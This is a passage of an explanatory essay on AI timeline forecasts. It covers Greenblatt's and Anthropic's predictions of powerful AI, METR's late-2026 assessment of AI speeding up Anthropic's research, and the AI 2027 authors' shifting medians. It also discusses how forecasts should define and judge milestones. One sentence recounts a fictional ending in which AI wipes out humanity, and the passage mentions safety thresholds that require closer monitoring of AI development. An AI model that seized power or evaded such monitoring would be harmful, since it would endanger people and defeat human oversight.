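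Greenblatt's 6% rested mainly on a trend in AI time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The trend pointed to 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, far short of automating an engineer's whole job. Greenblatt also thought powerful AI might come one to four years after automated engineering. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that AI could barely do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier, so a trend based on such a short history might not be a good guide.

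### Checking the forecast before the deadline

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until mid-2027 to check Anthropic's forecast, so he worked out what the preceding months should look like if it was right. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, where AI of roughly the required ability arrives in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was at about the level the scenario had predicted for June 2025, 27 months before that AI arrives. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, those 27 months of progress had to fit into 17, so he compressed the schedule to about 60% of its length and adjusted some steps by judgement.

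| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not stated | Virtually all AI research and development |
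| March 2027 | Not stated | Powerful AI |

A fivefold speed-up means AI helps as much as if engineers did all their engineering work, including meetings, five times as fast. Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower than in the table. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the table's entry for March 2026, with a speed-up of about 1.75 times.

The best evidence about what happened comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The Indian Express reported the main findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few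 months earlier with another model.

Taken at face value, 12 times is well ahead of the table, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In a forum thread started by wunan, a commenter said that a lower set of self-reports would put Anthropic ahead of Greenblatt's timeline, but suspected that they were inflated.

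Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a similar figure without relying on what employees said. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. She reasoned that if overall progress doubled and computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, speeding up discovery by a given factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor, here about four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find, so the labour multiplier needed by now might be around ten.

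Cotra called this very uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on the squaring step and on the estimate that progress had doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. At 1.4, the same reasoning would imply a much smaller gain for researchers.

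Progress towards full automation looks less advanced than progress on productivity. According to the table, AI should be doing virtually all research engineering by December 2026. In October, as The Indian Express reported, people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. So the evidence to December doesn't confirm Anthropic's forecast, but it is also far from the clear failure that Greenblatt expected. His own forecast for 2026 looks too low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

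However, Greenblatt had said in advance how he would respond to evidence like this. If engineers were working about three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks that take several weeks, he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his own dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should admit its mistake. These statements are close to the contingent predictions that theorists of forecast testing recommend.

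### Where Greenblatt and Anthropic stand now

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He identified his mistake as underestimating AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, but it was around 20 times as long.

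He said this didn't shorten his timeline even more because much AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and he found AI still weak at such judgement. In the title of a post on the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made employees four times as productive. The April forecast came before METR's investigation, so it doesn't show what he made of the results.

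Anthropic's position is less clear. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced co-founder Sam McCandlish's response to METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised a report with the company's own analysis. In May another co-founder, Jack Clark, had said there was an over 60% chance that AI would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026).

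Clark's event resembles the minimum that Greenblatt read into the 2025 forecast, but Clark's deadline is 18 months later. Someone who gives 60% by the end of 2028 might give 45% or 10% by July 2027. So Clark's figure doesn't renew or withdraw the old forecast, and neither does McCandlish's statement. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a probability for July 2027 before then.

### Ninety per cent of which code?

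Amodei made one prediction with an earlier deadline. In the spring of 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that after a year "we may be in a world" where it wrote practically all of it. Because of the word "may", almost no outcome could prove the second part wrong, but the first part should be testable, with a deadline of about September 2025.

When Redwood Research published Greenblatt's analysis that November, he believed the prediction had not come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant. Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic employees added to the company's shared codebase and a larger share of their throwaway scripts. The percentage therefore depends on which code is counted, even within one company, and companies that had barely adopted AI would lower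 the worldwide share.

The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Suppose a company's engineers add 100,000 lines to its products in a month, 60,000 of them written by AI. They also run 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 390,000 of them written by AI. AI wrote 60% of the code if only the products count, and 90% if the scripts count too. Amodei's defenders and critics could each cite a different figure accurately.

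Greenblatt also objected that the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how useful it is. Some Anthropic employees reported being only 20–40% faster when AI was already writing much of their code. A better prediction would have specified the companies, the kind of code, and how to count lines that AI wrote and a person then edited. It would also have included a forecast of how much more work the engineers would get done, since that is what matters for judging whether powerful AI is near.

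### When people dispute that AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, people disagreed about whether it was already AGI. Further tests can't settle that dispute if the two sides mean different things by the term. Forecasters who predicted AGI by 2027 and sceptics who predicted the opposite can each choose the answer that fits their prediction. If nobody wrote down a definition, neither side can show that the other has changed it.

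Forecasting sites such as Metaculus deal with this by publishing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Simple criteria, such as the graduate exams in Metaculus's parity question, are easier to judge but can fail to capture what people care about. Greenblatt's criteria for powerful AI come much closer to that, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company could carry on its research without staff.

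It helps to forecast several milestones with separate definitions. In his April forecast, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt used a milestone that Cotra had proposed, called parity. AI reaches parity in AI research when a company would be better off dismissing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave this a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and gave about 26% to full automation, where dismissing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031 in AI research, but late 2034 across industry, related research and warfare. A reader told only that he expected AI to match people in the early 2030s would not know which milestone he meant.

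Sceptics need criteria too. Someone who says that a new model isn't AGI should be able to point to an earlier statement of what would count as AGI. Without one, the sceptic can call any missing ability essential once AI has acquired the others.

The date of arrival may be uncertain even with a clear definition, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's evidence included three internal models better than any available to the public. Mowshowitz reports that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Forecasters should therefore specify whether the system has to exist by the deadline or be on sale by then. If existence is enough, the judge needs to wait, perhaps six months or a year, for evidence to come out.

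### When the forecaster is also the judge

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI chose this goal, took the measurements and declared success, so an outsider can't tell whether it met the goal or read the word "intern" generously. OpenAI may well be right, since its staff know more about its models than anyone else does.

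OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the company's dates in 2025, he called them internal goals and said they might be quite wrong. Greenblatt noted that it was unclear how far this was a prediction. A company can set a goal it expects to miss, and missing it then shows nothing about the company's judgement. OpenAI could remove the doubt by giving a probability of meeting the date.

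A company can also have reasons to deny that it has reached a milestone. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI doing the research. Crossing the threshold creates work for Anthropic because, as 80,000 Hours notes, the company plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

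In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached this threshold, and it let METR check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

An outside judge with this much access is much better than a company's word, but the public still has to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both may be true, and METR's right to disclose the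 redactions at least lets readers know what they are missing.

Even complete openness might not have produced a clear verdict. METR's best estimate was that progress had roughly doubled, almost exactly Anthropic's threshold, but it thought anything from 1.3 to three times was possible. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it. The policy would be easier to apply if it stated whether a best estimate above the threshold is enough, or whether the judge has to be, say, 90% sure.

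Before the deadline, companies can agree with a judge on such a standard of proof, on what the judge may see and publish, and on what happens if evidence stays secret. One sensible rule would be to record a success as unconfirmed if the company withholds the evidence. For a safety threshold, the judge should instead presume that it has been crossed, so that a company can't avoid its obligations by withholding data.

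### When the condition fails

Many forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In November 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters again expected their decisive milestone in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They also called for a pause in that post. Greenblatt wrote in April that his forecasts mostly left out aggressive government action to slow AI, and that this might be a mistake.

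A conditional forecast works like a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose forecasters predict AGI in 2027 on the condition that governments don't pause development. If governments impose a year-long pause that January and no AGI arrives that year, this doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong. Sceptics who predicted no AGI in 2027 would be right about the event, but they couldn't claim that it confirmed their view of the technology.

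Such a condition is reasonable when the forecast is meant to warn people. A warning that a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it isn't refuted when they repair it. But people can disagree about what counts as "substantial", as events in 2026 show. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for some weeks. On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, as ETV Bharat reported, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters. Yet METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up over the year. A few weeks of partial pauses might explain why a forecast missed by a month, but they would be a poor excuse for one that missed by two years.

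Forecasters can limit these excuses by defining the condition. They might count a slowdown as substantial only if the leading company stops training its most capable models for at least three months. For shorter pauses, they could extend the deadline by the time lost. They should also say who decides whether the condition has been met, because outsiders may not know what a company has paused.

Forecasters can also publish an unconditional forecast next to the conditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. Her unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. Anyone can score that figure whether or not a slowdown happens. People making plans also need it, since they have to prepare for both possibilities.

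Anthropic's forecast of March 2025 had no such condition. If the industry slows down in 2027 and powerful AI fails to arrive, Anthropic may fairly cite the slowdown as the reason, but the forecast will still have been wrong. A company that wanted that protection could have written something like this, with invented figures:

> There is a 50% chance that by 30 June 2027 at least one company will have an AI, released or not, that could continue the company's AI research without human help at least as fast as its staff could. The forecast is void if the leading company stops training its most capable models for three months or more before then. Allowing for the possibility of such a pause, the chance is 40%. An outside group with access to the companies' data will judge by 31 December 2027 whether it is more likely than not that a company had such an AI by the June deadline, and will report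 what evidence it could not publish.

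## How the AI 2027 authors' forecasts changed, April 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional American company automates its programming early in 2027 and then the rest of its AI research. By the end of that year it has AI far more capable than any human. In one of the story's two endings, the AI wipes out humanity.

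When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were already later. Many press reports missed this distinction. The authors have since published new dates every few months, usually with reasons, so outsiders can trace most of the changes to particular assumptions.

### The record

The authors forecast several milestones. Until December 2025, one was the Superhuman Coder (SC), an AI that can do all of a company's coding as well as its best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. They then replaced it with the Automated Coder (AC). A company has an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when, roughly, it would rather give up all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating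 AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, which is what the authors mean by AGI.

The dates up to January 2026 come mainly from a history the AI Futures Project compiled that month. The April 2026 dates come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August dates from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), and the November dates from the post in which Lifland and colleagues returned to 2027. Kokotajlo's forecasts were as follows.

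| Date of forecast | Milestone | Statistic | Value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | Median, inferred later | About 2070 | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | AGI | Median, inferred later | About 2050 | None recorded |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | Median | 2030 | None recorded |
| August 2021 | AGI | Median | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | AGI | Median | 2027 | None recorded |
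| February 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real research |
| April 2025 | "Intelligence explosion" | Median | 2028 | As in February |
| August 2025 | AGI | Median | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's analysis |
| November 2025 | AGI | Rough central estimate | Around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
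| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | Mostly followed the new model |
| January 2026 | AC | Median | Late 2029 | Mostly followed the new model |
| April 2026 | AC | Median | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons, and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | AC | Median | November 2027 | New methods, based on engineers' productivity and on revenue |
| August 2026 | SAR | Median | About the end of 2028 | As for AC |
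| November 2026 | SAR | Judged likely | In 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | AGI | Probability, range for all the authors | 35–65% before 2028 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Lifland started with later dates and changed them more.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Statistic | Value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformative AI | Median | 2060 | Suspected that people in AI safety lean towards early dates |
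| July 2022 | AGI | Median | About 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | AGI | Median | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | Median | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | AGI | Median | 2032 | Early results from the group's first model, and high scores on a research benchmark |
| April 2025 | SC | Model output, two versions | 2027 and 2028 | Not applicable |
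| April 2025 | SC | Median | 2030 | Allowed for errors and missing factors in the model |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2031 | Added a year to his SC date |
| July 2025 | AGI | Median | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | AGI | Median | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |
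| January 2026 | AC | Median | Early 2032 | The new model, adjusted by judgement |
| April 2026 | AC | Median | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | Median | January 2030 | New methods, as for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | Judged likely | In 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | AGI | Probability, range for all the authors | 35–65% before 2028 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

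Some of the early entries are reconstructions. Lifland, who compiled the history, derived the 2070 entry from Kokotajlo's Metaculus forecast of a 30% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040. When someone had named only a year, Lifland used the middle of that year. On that basis, between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. In April 2026, both moved earlier by about 18 months, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

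The November figures are hard to compare with the August figures because the authors had changed their main milestone from AC to SAR. But SAR is harder to reach, since an AI that can do all of a company's research can also do its coding. If Lifland thought in November that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, his median for AC, which had been January 2030, must have moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. Kokotajlo's SAR date moved at least a year earlier.

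### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, shortly after the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the group's first timelines model. The larger change came when the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that model.

The new model starts from METR's trend in AI time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The user guesses what time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder. The model converts this into "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power for training. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level, given its chips and staff. Shortages of chips or investment can slow progress, and AI that assists researchers can speed it up. The authors also let time horizons grow faster than exponentially, because an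 AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

After AC, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. AI reaches SAR when its research taste matches that of the best human researchers. From then on, the model calculates whether AI can keep improving itself ever faster, or whether new ideas become so hard to find that progress stalls until more chips arrive. Depending on the inputs, the step from SAR to superintelligence can take months or much longer.

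With median inputs, the first model gave a date of 2027 or 2028 for SC, and the new one gave 2032 for full coding automation. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the difference to the new model's smaller speed-ups from AI before it can do all the coding. For illustration, suppose full automation requires six years of progress at the pace of people working without AI. It would take three years if AI doubled that pace on average, and five if AI added only 20%.

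The authors wrote that these improvements to the model had changed their views more than any new evidence about AI. So their dates moved into the 2030s mainly because they thought their earlier calculation had been wrong, although Kokotajlo also thought progress was a little behind the scenario. Their new dates therefore also depended heavily on how much AI was speeding up research, which nobody had measured well.

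In December, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC with Lifland's inputs. He set his own forecast at mid-2032 in case the model had unknown flaws or companies ran short of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model's result and was glad he had. His AGI forecast was about 18 months earlier than the model's because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips and running the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that he mostly followed the model over his own intuition that AC was no more than five years away.

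### Why they moved earlier in spring and summer 2026

In January 2026 METR revised its time-horizon measurements. *METR Time Horizons* reports that in the original trend, time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. For recent models in the revised data, the doubling time was about three and a half months, or growth of about ten times a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a doubling time of five and a half months. By April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate to four months and Lifland had cut his to four and a half.

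Kokotajlo also changed his guess, used in the model, about which test result would indicate an Automated Coder (AC). He had thought an AC would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. He did not change the definition of AC.

A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks at an 80% success rate and a working year has 2,000 hours. Three-year tasks are then 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at five and a half months per doubling. Doubling every four months instead shortens this by about 19 months, to 50, and lowering the requirement to one-year tasks shortens it by about another six, to 44. The real model gives different figures because it includes AI's help with research.

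The evidence for the faster trend was better than the evidence for the lower requirement, but it was also noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, to be about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had sometimes guessed how long they would take people. In January Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

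The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to other evidence. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release. Some company researchers whom the group respected were still forecasting early automation. Events seemed to be moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario's fictional company automates its coding about 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

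Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August, Lifland and colleagues addressed this weakness in their model by adding two other ways of estimating the date. One was based on AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, was based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simple form of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, so the gain was 1. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. The gain must double about 4.2 times to grow 19-fold. Kokotajlo assumed it doubles every five months, so the Automated Coder would arrive after 21 months, in May 2028.

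The starting figure for uplift is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months before. Taken literally, those reports mean that the uplift above 1 doubled every two months. But Anthropic's best model was unusually far above the trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

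All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is less reassuring than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors still disagreed a good deal, mostly about how late AC might arrive. Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's equivalent dates were June 2027 and October 2070. All these figures assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

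### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a description quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, staff numbers and surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't take payment for such work and depends on donations, though companies give it free use of their models.

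METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3, in October 2026 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the benchmark index used for the figure of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. 80,000 Hours explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it had lasted. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had contributed much of it in late 2025. It gave little weight to the staff's claims of a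 twelvefold gain in productivity, because the claims came from informal polls that people answered with little thought, and because one employee's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

The 80% figure is the hardest of these for an outsider to check, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of the reasoning behind it from METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. So even someone who read the full report might not have been able to confirm the figure.

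METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures easily checked tasks. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

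The whole frontier may not have sped up as much as Anthropic. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding fits poorly with the 80% but doesn't directly contradict METR, which had ruled out only training compute as an explanation.

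### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range, 2.6 for the top, and 1.3 for the 1.4 figure that includes other companies.

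Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the authors' August models, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. That would be enough to reject the model under the conventional 5% threshold. But nobody had agreed on this test beforehand, and METR's figure is uncertain. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the model did much less badly.

The authors had lengthened their timelines in 2025 largely because they came to expect smaller speed-ups from AI before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, that expectation was too low by late 2026, and the speed-up would be five months ahead even of the original scenario. This comparison covers only how much AI accelerates research. When the authors checked a wider set of AI 2027's predictions in August, they found progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

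They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in productivity from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
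| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods use the same few figures from Anthropic, so an error in those figures would shift several dates at once. The date from Davidson's model depends on the assumption that AI can keep accelerating software progress without extra chips.

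The last method produces the earliest date and needs the most caution. The authors took thousands of runs of their August model and discarded those in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AI usually already had research taste close to that of a median human researcher. Runs with such a large speed-up had been very rare, so the result depends on inputs that the authors had considered unlikely three months before. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining runs.

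The authors called their analysis of what had gone wrong with the model highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They warned that they had worked in haste and might have made some errors in the modelling, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main findings. They may be right, but until they know why the model failed, they can't be sure how much to correct it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thought the report was a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner, but he was less sure that superintelligence would soon follow. Progress had roughly doubled without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, and he took this as evidence against the strictest views of how much such shortages limit progress. He also thought some of the speed-up had come from progress becoming easier to make, as with reinforcement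 learning, where AI learns by trial and error. In his view, this too made it more likely that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. His distinction between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence explains how someone can think SAR likely in 2027 and give AGI only a 35% chance before 2028.

### How much work AI can finish alone

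Naam thinks forecasts like these overlook how AI performs on real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. From these data, he calculated that AI reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as high as the Google figure and 33 times as high as the OpenAI figure. In the original AI 2027 scenario, AI could by now complete coding tasks that take months, which Naam considers an overestimate of more than a hundredfold.

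Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the code in question may be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this and credits the AI 2027 authors with expecting a gap. But a tenfold difference in speed doesn't account for a gap of 33 or 41 times. He suspects that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier.

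If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, the predicted events would arrive about 20 months late (five doublings at four months each), but the forecasts would not be refuted. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend implies.

Results at lower success rates look more favourable to the AI 2027 authors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring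 training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

The relevant success rate depends on how people use the AI. An assistant that fails half the time can still save researchers many hours if they can quickly spot the failures. Replacing the researchers requires an AI that fails less often or detects its own mistakes. METR's and Naam's findings are therefore compatible. METR measured how fast a company with human researchers improves its models, and found that AI contributed mainly as an assistant. Naam measured how much AI can do reliably without those researchers.

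Naam's objection is stronger against the April forecast, which relied on time horizons, than against the November one, which relies mainly on the pace of progress. But the November forecast still assumes that fast progress with human help will soon give AI the judgement to work without that help, which nobody has shown yet.

Ten days after the authors' update, METR published some evidence about such judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical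 arguments. Designing a useful test is close to what the AI Futures Project means by research taste, so these results are a reason to doubt that SAR will arrive in 2027. However, METR tested public models, and Anthropic has better ones that it hasn't released.

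## The headline and the forecast behind it

AI 2027 kept its title as its authors' dates moved later and then earlier, even though their medians were later than 2027 from the day they published it. When critics cite the title to hold the authors to 2027, the authors can respond with the probabilities they published.

### Why the year stayed

On AXRP, Lifland recalled writing the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was still 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He wrote that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's "modal prediction", and because "it would be annoying to change". Since Alexander and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, he suggested treating the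 story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a four in five chance that events would go more slowly.

The most likely year in a forecast can also be an early one. In the invented table of AGI dates given earlier, 2027 is the most likely year, and the earliest 20% of outcomes fall before about the end of May that year.

Lifland later confirmed the practical reason for keeping the story in 2027, saying that moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. That doesn't explain why the authors didn't put their medians directly under the title, which would have taken a few minutes.

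### How 2027 became 2034

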